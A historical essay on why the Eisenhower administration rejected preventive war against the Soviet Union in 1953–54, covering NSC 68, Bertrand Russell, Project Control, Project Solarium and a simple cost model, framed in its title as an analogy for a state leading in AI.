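# Why the Eisenhower administration refused preventive war against the Soviet Union, and what the refusal says about a lead in AI

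## What is preventive war, and how had the United States dealt with the idea before 1953?

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. In 1953 and 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had to decide whether to fight one against the Soviet Union. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons but expected to lose that lead within a few years. Some officers and officials wanted to use the lead while it lasted, through war or a showdown that risked war, but Eisenhower refused. His reasons are also of interest today because a state that leads in artificial intelligence and expects its rivals to catch up may face a similar choice.

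The argument for preventive war was already eight years old when Eisenhower took office in 1953. His predecessor, Harry Truman, had rejected it publicly, and Truman's officials had argued against it at greater length in secret.

### Prevention and preemption

A state launches a preemptive strike because it believes its enemy is about to attack. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, gives the US Department of Defense definitions of preemption and preventive war. Preemption requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Those who start a preventive war believe that conflict is inevitable but not imminent, and that delay would be riskier.

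Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, is the usual example of preemption, although historians dispute whether Egypt would have attacked. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive, since its main justification was what Iraq might later do with its weapons. The Bush administration nevertheless described its policy as preemptive, so the labels in official papers are unreliable. An older, stricter legal test rules out any preventive war. After British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship supplying rebels in Canada, in 1837, Secretary of State Daniel Webster held that anticipatory force was justified only by a danger that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation.

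The temptation to wage preventive war comes from what political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Blitz objects that people who reason this way claim a certainty about the other side's intentions that nobody has. Blitz adds that a preventive attack tends to seem justified afterward, because the victim fights back and so looks like the enemy the attacker feared.

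### The end of the monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first device. The test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The United States still had the lead, but American officials next feared atomic plenty, the 1950s term for a Soviet stockpile large enough to cripple the United States however many bombs the Americans had. Atomic plenty could arrive while the United States still had many times more bombs, well before nuclear parity, when each side can inflict comparable and unacceptable damage on the other.

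Three bodies did most of the work on this problem:

- The National Security Council (NSC) was the president's forum for security policy, and its numbered papers recorded drafts and decisions.
- The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the heads of the armed services; Admiral Arthur Radford chaired them from August 1953.
- Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the Air Force command that held the long-range nuclear bombers, and at its *Commanders Conference* (1950) that April its staff briefed the Air Force's leaders on the plan for an atomic offensive.

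Nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union had or would have. The main estimate of 1950 appeared in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review sent to Truman in April. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of that year and 200 by mid-1954, and it called the point when the Soviets would have 200 a "critical date" (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*). In the same month an Air Force general, Kenney (1950), wrote to his chief of staff that the Soviet Union might have as many as 300 by mid-1952. His figure assumed that each Soviet reactor produced half as much as an American one. He granted that the true number might be much lower, but he recalled how badly Americans had underestimated Japan before the Second World War, and he wanted planners to work from what was possible.

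Later papers moved the date. *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* (NSC 153/1), which Lay (1953) circulated and Eisenhower approved in June 1953, placed the danger a few years off. A 1954 paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* gave the date as July 1957.

| Date of estimate | Where it appears | What it expected of the Soviet Union |
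|---|---|---|
| April 1950 | NSC 68 | 10–20 bombs by mid-1950, 200 by mid-1954 |
| April 1950 | Kenney | Possibly 300 bombs by mid-1952 |
| June 1953 | Lay (NSC 153/1) | Power to "damage critically" the United States and its allies, probably in the next few years |
| 1954 | State Department | A "high capability" for strategic nuclear attack by July 1957 |

These entries do not all measure the same thing, so the shift from 1954 to 1957 is only approximate. Those who favoured striking early could still use it to argue that time was running out but had not yet run out, while their opponents could reply that the forecast kept changing.

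### Russell and von Neumann

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known civilian linked to preventive war, and accounts of what he said vary considerably. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, went through his statements by date. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In a magazine article that October, he proposed something close to it. He called for a world confederation with a monopoly of force and argued that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join after time to reflect.

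Russell repeated the idea for three years, growing less confident that the threat would be enough. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance should offer Russia membership or war, and that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". By May 1948 communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Moscow was still rejecting the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Russell then wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." That November, answering questions at Westminster School in London, he listed three outcomes if Soviet policy did not change: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He preferred the first. When newspapers reported that he had urged immediate war, he denied it.

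Scholars still dispute whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins thinks it does, in a conditional and milder form, because Russell in public usually expected the Soviet Union to give way. Blitz thinks it does not, because the threat was meant to avoid war. Lackey (1996) replies to both in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* that such a threat works only if the other side believes it, and that Stalin would probably have believed it only if Truman had publicly committed himself to carrying it out. On this argument, the choice was between a bluff and a real commitment to kill on a vast scale.

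Lackey is more convincing on the practical point. A government that issues such an ultimatum lets its opponent decide whether there will be a war, and Russell came to accept this. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (reprinted in The Spectator, 1996). The showdowns that officials proposed in 1953 and 1954 were ultimatums of the same type.

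Russell's case also depended on the monopoly. In 1947 he had argued that war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin" because only one side would have atomic bombs, and nobody could assume that after August 1949. He was still known for advocating preventive war, however. Bone's *Two Letters: Preventive War, 1950–51* records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned his "recent statements" on the subject by 28 votes to 8.

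The evidence on John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is much thinner. Writers on the period often quote him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the line through two later books to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine, "Passing of a Great Mind". If von Neumann said it, he was recommending war outright, with nothing the Soviet Union could do to avert it. But the remark is reported and undated, which makes it weak evidence for what he would have advised a president to do.

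### Military thinking before 1950

Officers came to the question of preventive war because they had no reliable defence against bombers, and the obvious way to stop an atomic attack was to destroy the aircraft before they took off. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) follows this idea through the reports of the late 1940s. In one of them, from 1947, the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that the United States must revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this change. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs in brackets and a note that so large a change was a political decision for him to make.

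The Bikini board wanted authority to hit an enemy who was preparing to attack. Much of that is preemption, so Gentile is too broad in calling all of this preventive war. Other officers went further. Major General Orvil Anderson, who wrote much of the official survey of the bombing of Japan, argued there that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, any serious Soviet bomber programme would be an act of war, even if no attack was near.

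The 1949 Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, gave strong reason to doubt that an atomic offensive would end a war with the Soviet Union. It estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. The report still valued the offensive as the only way to inflict serious damage quickly.

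### NSC 68

*NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes to Paul Nitze, a State Department official, lays out four courses for the United States: to carry on as before, to withdraw into isolation, to go to war, or to build up Western strength much faster. Its discussion of the third course is the fullest treatment of preventive war from the Truman years.

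Nitze set out two arguments for war. The first was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because that suited it for the time being. The second was that democracies might never mobilise properly except in the crisis of a war, and he conceded that history strongly supported this. Both arguments assumed that an American attack could gain a decisive advantage, and he thought that assumption was wrong. The United States could deliver a heavy atomic blow and very little else, which would probably not make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow, and the free institutions of Western Europe would not survive it.

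Nitze's other reasons were moral and political. He thought Americans would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, and these doubts would be more common abroad than at home, especially in Western Europe. They would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards, and victory would do little to help the United States win the contest of ideas. Nitze insisted that these considerations were just as important even though they could not be measured.

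NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but allowed preemption, meaning that the United States could attack if the attack was plainly a counter to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". It noted that modern weapons made landing the first blow more and more valuable. Eisenhower's war plans later took the same position on both prevention and preemption.

The paper dealt more briefly with Russell's kind of ultimatum. Nitze stated as fact that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on the Soviet Union. He recommended using the lead as protection during a rapid build-up, to postpone, in effect, the date of greatest danger.

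This reasoning had two weaknesses that left it open to later attack. The military objection was based on the forces of 1950, so it would weaken as the American stockpile grew. Nitze's forecast could also be used to argue for preventive war. In the chapter of *NSC 68* on atomic armaments, he warned that once Moscow could hope to destroy American atomic power by surprise, two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". A reader who believed this could argue that the United States should attack before Moscow reached that point.

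### August and September 1950

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made preventive war a subject of public debate. On 25 August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace" in a speech at the Boston naval shipyard's 150th anniversary, before a crowd that TIME put at 100,000. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, an account of the controversy, he compared this role to that of the patriots who began the Revolution, and he said the country should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." The administration disowned the speech within two days, but many members of the public liked it. Much of their enthusiasm came from ignorance, since they tended to think atomic bombs would guarantee victory and did not know how few there were.

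Days later Anderson, by then head of the Air War College in Alabama, spoke to a local reporter. TIME's *The Five Nests* reported that he denied advocating preventive war and called instead for "the shedding of illusions", saying that the United States was already at war. He said that if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. He later admitted that he had made up the number five, although his plan to destroy the whole Soviet atomic force depended on knowing where it was.

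General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended Anderson and ordered an investigation. The Air Force then sent him to Texas to command a wing that TIME described as training mechanics and riggers. Matthews kept his post until 1951, when he became ambassador to Ireland, according to the Truman Library's *Matthews, Francis P. Papers*. Neither penalty settled the argument over preventive war. *The Five Nests* reported that many others shared Anderson's opinion in private. Anderson had lectured on the subject to officers at the college for hours at a time, and he was punished for stating his opinion in a newspaper.

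Truman himself rejected preventive war in a broadcast about Korea on the evening of 1 September (Truman Library, 1950). The seventh of his eight points was: "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." He called such war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States," and offered no military reasoning. He was blunter in his memoirs, which Gentile quotes: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

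### The position in 1953

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and at first left the existing policy against preventive war unchanged. That June, with the president's approval, Lay circulated NSC 153/1, which replaced the main Truman papers. Its summary of existing policy included the line that American policy "rejects both preventive war and isolation", without giving reasons. Two paragraphs later, the paper predicted that within a few years Soviet atomic power, possibly including thermonuclear weapons, would probably be enough to damage the United States critically.

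Every advocate of early war since 1945 had relied on that prediction. Nitze's military objection was three years old and was based on a smaller American arsenal. Over the next eighteen months, officers and officials again made the case for early war to Eisenhower, and he could not answer it just by citing the policy he had inherited.

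## What was the case for attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up?

The officers and officials who wanted to use the American lead seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Gentile gives one reason: striking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured preventive war in the late 1940s were "often cryptic" about it. Pieced together from the papers and briefings of 1953 and 1954, the argument has five premises:

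- The Soviet leadership is permanently hostile to the United States.
- Atomic plenty is coming, probably within a few years.
- Once it arrives, war is likely.
- The United States can win a war now, at a cost it can bear.
- Nothing short of war will stop Soviet strength from growing.

Soviet hostility and growing strength were, by themselves, a reason to arm and wait. The case for attacking also depended on the claims that war would come later anyway, that the United States could win now, and that nothing else would remove the threat, all of which had much weaker support.

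### The evidence for the premises

The forecast of atomic plenty was the part of the argument least open to dispute. NSC 162/2, the basic national security policy paper that Eisenhower approved in October 1953, accepted it. The text on the teaching site Alpha History says that the Soviet Union "soon may have" the means to deal a crippling blow to American industry and to the United States' ability to keep fighting. NSC 162/2 judged that air defences could make such a blow less likely but could not rule it out. It put Soviet military spending at about a sixth of national output. It expected the Soviet Union to improve its equipment and enlarge its atomic stockpile over the next two years without increasing the size of its forces.

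It was easier to document Soviet hostility than to predict whether it would last. In a paper on disarmament that the State Department later printed, the Joint Chiefs described a continuous series of broken agreements "from Yalta to Korea". But Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson, 1998) counts his death among the events that changed the international situation that year. The case for war assumed, before anyone knew much about his successors, that they would be as hostile as he had been.

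The claim that war would probably come later had the least support. NSC 162/2 said the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war deliberately. An advocate of early war could reply that this judgement covered only the next few years, before atomic plenty. He could add that war might also start by miscalculation or, as Nitze had warned, from the temptation to strike first. But these replies were speculation about a situation no government had yet faced.

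*Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) quotes two older objections to this sort of forecasting. Bismarck said he had always opposed fighting a war merely because it might become inevitable later, since he could not "look into Providence's cards". William Borden, who wrote a widely read book on American strategy in 1946, called the argument for preventive war defeatist and asked, "Who knows what hopes the passage of time may bring to realization?" Both men objected that the advocates treated a guess as knowledge and proposed to kill people on that basis, though neither showed that later war was unlikely.

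Whether the United States could win depended on what counted as winning. The Harmon Report had found that an atomic offensive would not defeat the Soviet Union, and Holloway notes that planners wrote this assumption into Offtackle, the emergency war plan that the Joint Chiefs then approved. The finding looked dated by 1953, when the American stockpile had grown to more than 1,000 weapons from about 300 in 1950. General Nathan Twining, who became Air Force chief of staff in mid-1953, described victory differently. When TIME asked him whether the Air Force could win a war that Russia started, he said yes, and added that a greater margin of superiority would bring a quicker win. If American bombers could destroy the Soviet bombers as they taxied out to attack, the United States would lose no cities, but if that took a day, some bombs would fall on America.

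Twining was describing a war that the Soviet Union began. An advocate of preventive war could extend his reasoning, since bombers would be even easier to destroy before they started to taxi. But this reasoning applied only to the air battle, and left open what the United States would do about the Soviet army in Europe or about governing a defeated Russia.

The advocates also had to show that no agreement could halt the Soviet build-up. The Joint Chiefs came close to saying so when they wrote that, given the Soviet record, bad faith would make any disarmament agreement "sterile", except as a way for Moscow to advance its own aims. Milder measures were still under discussion in 1954, including a halt to nuclear testing, which would have made it harder for either side to develop new weapons. The secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs about such a halt on 16 April, and they replied two weeks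 later in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954). Distrust of Soviet promises was a good argument against agreements that nobody could verify, but a weaker one against a test ban, because the United States had detected the Soviet test of 1949 from a distance.

### Why promises were not enough

Agreements mattered because they offered a way around the commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach it is that the rising side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain.

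Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 points in the fighting. The leading state has a 90 percent chance of winning today, so war now is worth 80 points to it (90 minus 10) and nothing to its rival (10 minus 10). Both would do better with a permanent division of 85 to 15.

The rival then catches up, and its chance of winning rises to 50 percent. War is now worth 40 points to it, so it will refuse any settlement that leaves the former leader with more than 60. The leader foresees this, so it fights today for 80 points rather than wait for at most 60. Both sides would have done better with the 85 to 15 division if anyone could have enforced it.

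The declining state in Fearon's example fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not its rival plans to attack. The commitment problem can therefore support a case for preventive war even if the Soviet Union never meant to start a general war, provided that it would use its new strength to demand more.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that the size and speed of the shift matter. A state gaining strength slowly can buy peace with concessions. When the shift is large and sudden, the rising state may have too little to offer now to make up for what its rival expects to lose later. Levy, another political scientist, points out that even a limited shift can prompt a preventive attack, because it weakens the stronger state's bargaining position. He thinks such an attack is most likely when the weaker state is about to cross an important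 military threshold, and his clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Atomic plenty was a second threshold of this kind.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the argument, because they make a later war more damaging to the rising state. Suppose that each side would lose 40 points in a war after atomic plenty, instead of 10. Fighting would then be worth only 10 points to the Soviet Union, so it might accept a peace that left the United States with as much as 90. The United States would be just as reluctant to fight, and might have to settle for as little as 10. The balance of forces does not determine where between 10 and 90 the American share would fall. An American who expected the worst could still want to fight now, but the model no longer supports that expectation.

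### How likely did later war have to be?

We can also compare the expected losses from striking now and from waiting. Let L1 be the losses in a war that the United States starts now, and L2 the losses in a war fought after the Soviet Union has caught up. Let q be the chance of that later war if the United States waits. A strike might not end the threat permanently, so let r be the chance of another war later even after a strike.

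Waiting then has an expected cost of q × L2. Striking costs L1 for certain, plus r × L2 for the possible second war. Striking costs less only if:

L1 + r × L2 < q × L2

Dividing both sides by L2 gives the break-even rule:

**q > L1/L2 + r**

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the rule works. The last column gives the yearly chance of war that would add up to each threshold over twenty years.

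| Invented case | L1 | L2 | r | Striking costs less if q exceeds | Equivalent yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American losses only | 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.30 | about 1.8% |
| American losses only, with a Soviet Union more set on revenge | 10 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.50 | about 3.4% |
| American, allied and Soviet losses | 100 | 150 | 0.1 | 0.77 | about 7.0% |

In the first case, a planner who put the risk of later war at only 2 percent a year, and looked twenty years ahead, would conclude that the United States should attack. Counting Soviet and allied dead changes the answer more than anything else in the table. A preventive war would kill enormous numbers of people in the Soviet Union however well it went for the United States, and Western Europe lay within reach of the Soviet army. Once those losses count, L1 is no longer small compared with L2, and only someone nearly certain of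 later war could justify striking. If the losses from war now would equal those from war later, no value of q would be high enough to justify it.

George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, had given reasons to think that r was large. *Project Control* (Dean 1984) records their reactions to a 1948 Air Force briefing on plans to bomb Soviet cities. Kennan said the attacks would convince Russians that the Americans were barbarians out to destroy Russian society, and that the Russians would fight on indefinitely. Bohlen thought the psychological effects might endanger peace for a hundred years. If they were right, a strike would raise the chance of the second war it was meant to prevent. Their objection to bombing cities applies less to a strike on airfields alone, although many airfields were close to cities.

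The rule leaves out some points in favor of war. It counts no losses from waiting unless war comes, although an armed truce is expensive and the Soviet Union might win concessions through threats. If those losses came to 5 points in the first case, the threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The rule also assumes that a second war after a strike would be as bad as one against an undamaged Soviet Union, which is probably too pessimistic.

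Other omitted considerations favor waiting. The losses from a strike are certain and immediate, while q is an estimate that may be badly wrong. Silverstone makes the related point that elected leaders could never show voters that the war they had prevented would have happened. A government that waits can also decide to strike later, at least until its lead is gone. While atomic plenty was expected to be several years away, the United States could put off the decision and learn more about Stalin's successors.

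### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

That date seemed much closer after 12 August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. The explosion was equivalent to about 400,000 tons of TNT, more than twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had tested a far larger device in November 1952, but it was too bulky to use as a weapon. The Soviet design was limited too, and Soviet scientists did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. But in 1953, American planners had to allow for another surprise like the one in 1949.

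Thermonuclear weapons made a large American lead in numbers matter less. NSC 68's danger point of 200 Soviet bombs was based on ordinary atomic bombs. With hydrogen bombs, a much smaller force could cripple the United States, and fewer aircraft would have to get through. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs had warned that if the Soviet Union was first to produce a thermonuclear weapon it could deliver, this would reduce the American lead and might strongly affect Soviet policy.

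The test's effect on the case for war depended on timing. In the first invented example, doubling the losses in a later war from 50 to 100 lowers the break-even point from 0.30 to 0.20, which favors striking. But if the Soviet Union already has a few hydrogen bombs and some survive the American strike, the losses in a war now might rise from 10 to 30, which would raise the break-even point to 0.40. The test made an early strike more attractive and a slightly later one much less attractive, so anyone who believed in preventive war had reason to think that the best moment would soon pass.

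### Pressure at the risk of war

In the same month as the test, Air Force officers completed a study called "The Coming National Crisis". David Alan Rosenberg describes it in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a history of American nuclear planning. The study warned that the United States was approaching a position it could not manage by military means. Before that happened, the country would have to choose between leaving its future to the goodwill of the Soviet leaders, whom the officers regarded as barbarians, and preparing to back decisions that might lead to general war.

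The officers demanded readiness to take great risks while the lead lasted, which falls short of proposing an attack. A government could have met that demand with firmer diplomacy backed by stronger forces. But the study's framing left little room for any choice except attack. It described deterrence only as dependence on Soviet goodwill, although a Soviet leader who held back for fear of American bombers would be acting out of self-interest. Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that worry about losing the lead was common across the government in these years, well beyond a few Air Force officers. On his reading, the study was an extreme version of that worry.

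Project Control was much larger. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who taught at the Air War College, had attended the 1948 briefing at which Kennan and Bohlen objected to bombing cities. According to Dean, Sleeper concluded that military planning had drifted from the aims of the country's political leaders. He wanted a way to use air power to change Soviet behaviour before a full-scale war began. Orvil Anderson, the college's former head, was one of his project's advisers.

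Sleeper took his model from the British, who had used aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s to control rebellious tribes in the Middle East more cheaply than they could with troops. He concluded from their experience that the United States would need air superiority, detailed intelligence, clear aims and constant communication with the enemy's leaders. It would also need a group inside the Soviet Union that was able to accept American terms, and it might have to put a new group in power to get one. The comparison fails because the tribes could not bomb London, whereas the Soviet Union had atomic weapons and could already do some damage to the United States or its allies.

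The project began work in August 1953 with a handful of staff, after Air Force headquarters had called the idea unusually significant but refused to pay for the team of almost 100 that Sleeper wanted. More than 100 student officers eventually took part. Academic consultants, among them the Harvard historian Edwin Reischauer and the economist Walt Rostow, reviewed their work. The teams first asked whether air power and other forms of pressure could have restrained Germany and Japan before the Second World War. They then applied their conclusions to the Soviet Union, in a plan with three phases:

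1. **Persuasion.** American aircraft would patrol across the Arctic to the edge of Soviet territory and fly reconnaissance missions deep inside it, to show that the United States had given up a purely defensive posture. Dean also lists the dismantling of the iron curtain and the unification of Germany under this heading, although they look more like demands than methods.
2. **Pressure.** If persuasion failed, the United States would use force while it still had strategic superiority. An atomic offensive was the main element, directed mostly at military targets and especially at the Soviet long-range air force.
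3. **Administration.** Air power would help to supervise the country after it had accepted American terms, with direct occupation if necessary.

Sleeper presented the plan as an alternative to destroying Soviet cities. Its first phase was coercion. If the Soviet Union refused to give way, the second phase was preventive war, which the United States could have started even when no Soviet attack was near. Like Russell's ultimatum, the plan left the decision about war to Moscow. It also had a deadline, because the planners assumed that the power to coerce would end once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity. They assumed American superiority would last until at least 1957. If persuasion was working slowly, the United States would face more pressure to use force as the deadline approached.

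A deeper problem was that the plan's military aims conflicted. Sleeper's teams wanted gradually increasing pressure to lead to early negotiations, an approach that Dean compares to the graduated response of the early 1960s. They also wanted to destroy the Soviet bomber force, but a limited attack on atomic bombers gives the survivors a reason to take off. By Twining's reasoning, the United States could hope to save its cities only by destroying the bombers very quickly, and a strike large enough to do that would leave little time to negotiate.

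The project's research also weakened one of the arguments for war. Its historians disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted most, but the prevailing view was that they put the survival of their regime and the security of the country ahead of world conquest. Such leaders might give way under pressure, as Sleeper hoped, but they would also be unlikely to risk everything by starting a nuclear war later. If the United States threatened to replace them, however, they would have little to lose by fighting.

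Sleeper's teams also wanted the United States to treat clear signs of aggressive preparation as an act of aggression that called for a preemptive strike. The Bikini board had suggested something similar in 1947. The proposal would have blurred the difference between prevention and preemption. If "preparation" meant bombers loading for an attack, this was ordinary preemption, but a looser reading could cover almost any military build-up. Leaders can also disguise a preventive war as a defensive one. Levy gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who wanted war to stop the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

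Senior officials took the plan seriously. Sleeper briefed the Air Force's top commanders in Florida on 24 May 1954, and the secretary of the Air Force wanted the White House briefed at once. That summer Sleeper presented the plan to Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson, CIA director Allen Dulles and Robert Cutler, who ran the NSC's work for the president. Admiral Radford, who argued for a harder line in the NSC later that year, was enthusiastic. He believed the United States had the military strength to carry out the plan, but thought it would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously. That condition was nearly impossible to meet, because an atomic war would expose Western Europe to Soviet retaliation.

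Sleeper returned to a bomber unit in 1954, and without him the plan soon faded. Dean, himself an Air Force officer, admired it as creative strategic thinking but conceded that the country would probably never have adopted such an aggressive policy. Morris Janowitz, a sociologist who had consulted on the project, later wrote that it lacked a basic sense of political reality.

### A proposal to start the war

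The Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group, a small planning staff, went further in May 1954. Rosenberg reports that the group proposed in a briefing that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union in the near future, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real danger. Sleeper's plan had left Moscow a chance to avoid war by accepting American terms, whereas the group's proposal aimed at war itself, with any provocation serving only to start it.

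The group asked the government to consider this course but stopped short of recommending it. Even so, these were officers working for the country's most senior military advisers, and their official briefing raised an idea that Anderson had lost his command over four years earlier. They raised it then because of the hydrogen bomb. The United States had tested a series of powerful thermonuclear weapons in the Pacific that spring, and the Soviet Union had yet to build a comparable force, so the gap between the losses in a war now and in a later war seemed unusually wide. That lowered the break-even point, but the group's conclusion still depended on a later war being likely and on a defeated Soviet Union staying defeated.

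Much of what historians know about the briefing comes from a note by General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, who heard it and protested.

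## Did Eisenhower himself consider it?

Eisenhower did consider preventive war, and he raised it before the Joint Chiefs' planners did. In September 1953, eight months before the Advance Study Group's briefing, he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the United States might one day have to ask whether it had a duty to start a war. Historians report that he raised the subject again in the National Security Council in mid-1954. They generally agree that he rejected the idea but dispute his motives.

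Eisenhower's intent in bringing up preventive war is less clear. He may have been tempted by it, or undecided, or he may have wanted his advisers to see where their arguments led. He said different things at different times, so each statement has to be read in context.

### Project Solarium

In the spring of 1953 Eisenhower ordered a secret review of strategy called Project Solarium. In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the State Department to lend people to the National War College, where three task forces would work for about six weeks, each making the case for a different policy. As a cover story, the organisers suggested saying that the group was reviewing national security education.

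Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, summarised what the teams proposed:

- Task Force A, under George Kennan, wanted to keep strong forces and alliances for many years and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war. Its members thought that time could work in the West's favour. They put the cost at about $40 billion a year, perhaps somewhat more.
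- Task Force B, under Major General James McCormack, wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and announce that any military advance across it would mean general war. A joint resolution of Congress would make the warning believable.
- Task Force C, under Admiral Richard Conolly, wanted a political, economic and covert offensive to break up the Soviet bloc. Its members thought that time was working against the United States, and that within five years the Soviet Union would be able to deal it a destructive blow.

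None of the teams proposed starting a war, not even Conolly's, which accepted the most danger. The existing policy was to reduce Soviet power "without unduly risking a general war". Conolly's team changed that condition to "without, however, initiating general war", which allowed greater risks but still ruled out an attack.

McCormack's team argued that atomic weapons left the United States two main choices: a preventive war while it had a wide lead, or whatever policy would secure the longest possible peace. Lay recorded the team's verdict, "Preventive war is rejected", without giving reasons. In preferring a long peace, the team assumed that changes inside the Soviet bloc could eventually work in the West's favour. Advocates of early war denied this, claiming that only war would stop the growth of Soviet strength.

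Historians have also written about a fourth option, an ultimatum giving Moscow a deadline to come to terms or face war. No team argued for it. The staffing plan of 18 May, which Eisenhower approved within days, provided for only three task forces, so either the organisers had already dropped the ultimatum or they never gave it the same standing as the other options. Its absence is weak evidence of Eisenhower's own view, because Cutler had drawn up the alternatives and the president may never have had to decide on it.

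The teams presented their work to Eisenhower and the Council on 16 July. He praised it warmly, then made several remarks that Cutler wrote down and attached to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). Eisenhower said that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one", and that no individual freedom would survive the next global war. He asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won, since Americans had been reluctant after earlier wars to occupy conquered territory properly. He also pointed out that the forward bases were on allied soil, so the allies would have to agree to American policy. While he listened, he pencilled a note that global war as a defence of freedom was "almost contradiction in terms".

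Eisenhower was talking about any global war, including one that the Soviet Union started, so he was not ruling on preventive war specifically. His remarks still damaged the case for it, because advocates of striking early had to show that victory would be worth having, and he doubted that it would be. Andrew Goodpaster, then a colonel on Conolly's team, said that Eisenhower had opposed the team's more aggressive policy from the outset. Goodpaster was recalling this years later, but his account fits what Cutler wrote down at the time.

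Eisenhower also warned that day that if a government spends years demanding more from a free people than they want to give, it has to use more and more controls. In the end it destroys the liberty it is defending and becomes what he called a garrison state. Nearly eight weeks later, the same fear led him to write about starting a war.

### The memorandum of 8 September 1953

Early in September, less than a month after the Soviet thermonuclear test, Dulles proposed "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions". The Eisenhower Library's *The President's Appointments* (1953) shows that Dulles saw Eisenhower at Lowry Air Force Base in Denver on 7 September. Eisenhower replied in writing the next day. The *United States National Security Policy* section of Foreign Relations of the United States prints the reply as document 89, directly after Dulles's memorandum.

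The passage about war has four steps:

1. The Soviet leaders know how destructive the new weapons are. If they still refuse any honest effort at international control, the United States must assume that they are thinking of using the weapons aggressively.
2. The United States would then have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could expect to suffer.
3. This readiness would deter an attack. But if the contest went on indefinitely, its cost would drive the United States either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government".
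4. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment".

The last step plainly describes preventive war, because the United States would choose the date and no Soviet attack would be imminent. But Eisenhower put it as a question, which would arise only if the Soviet Union refused controls and the contest then continued without end.

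The argument also has weak points. Moscow had reasons to refuse international control even if it was not planning an attack. It had far fewer weapons, and inspectors would have learned where they were. Eisenhower's standard for deterrence, that the United States must always be able to do more damage than it suffered, was also very expensive. The United States could deter an attack with much less, provided that enough of its bombers would survive to do damage that no Soviet leader would accept. At that lower cost, it might never have to choose between war and dictatorship.

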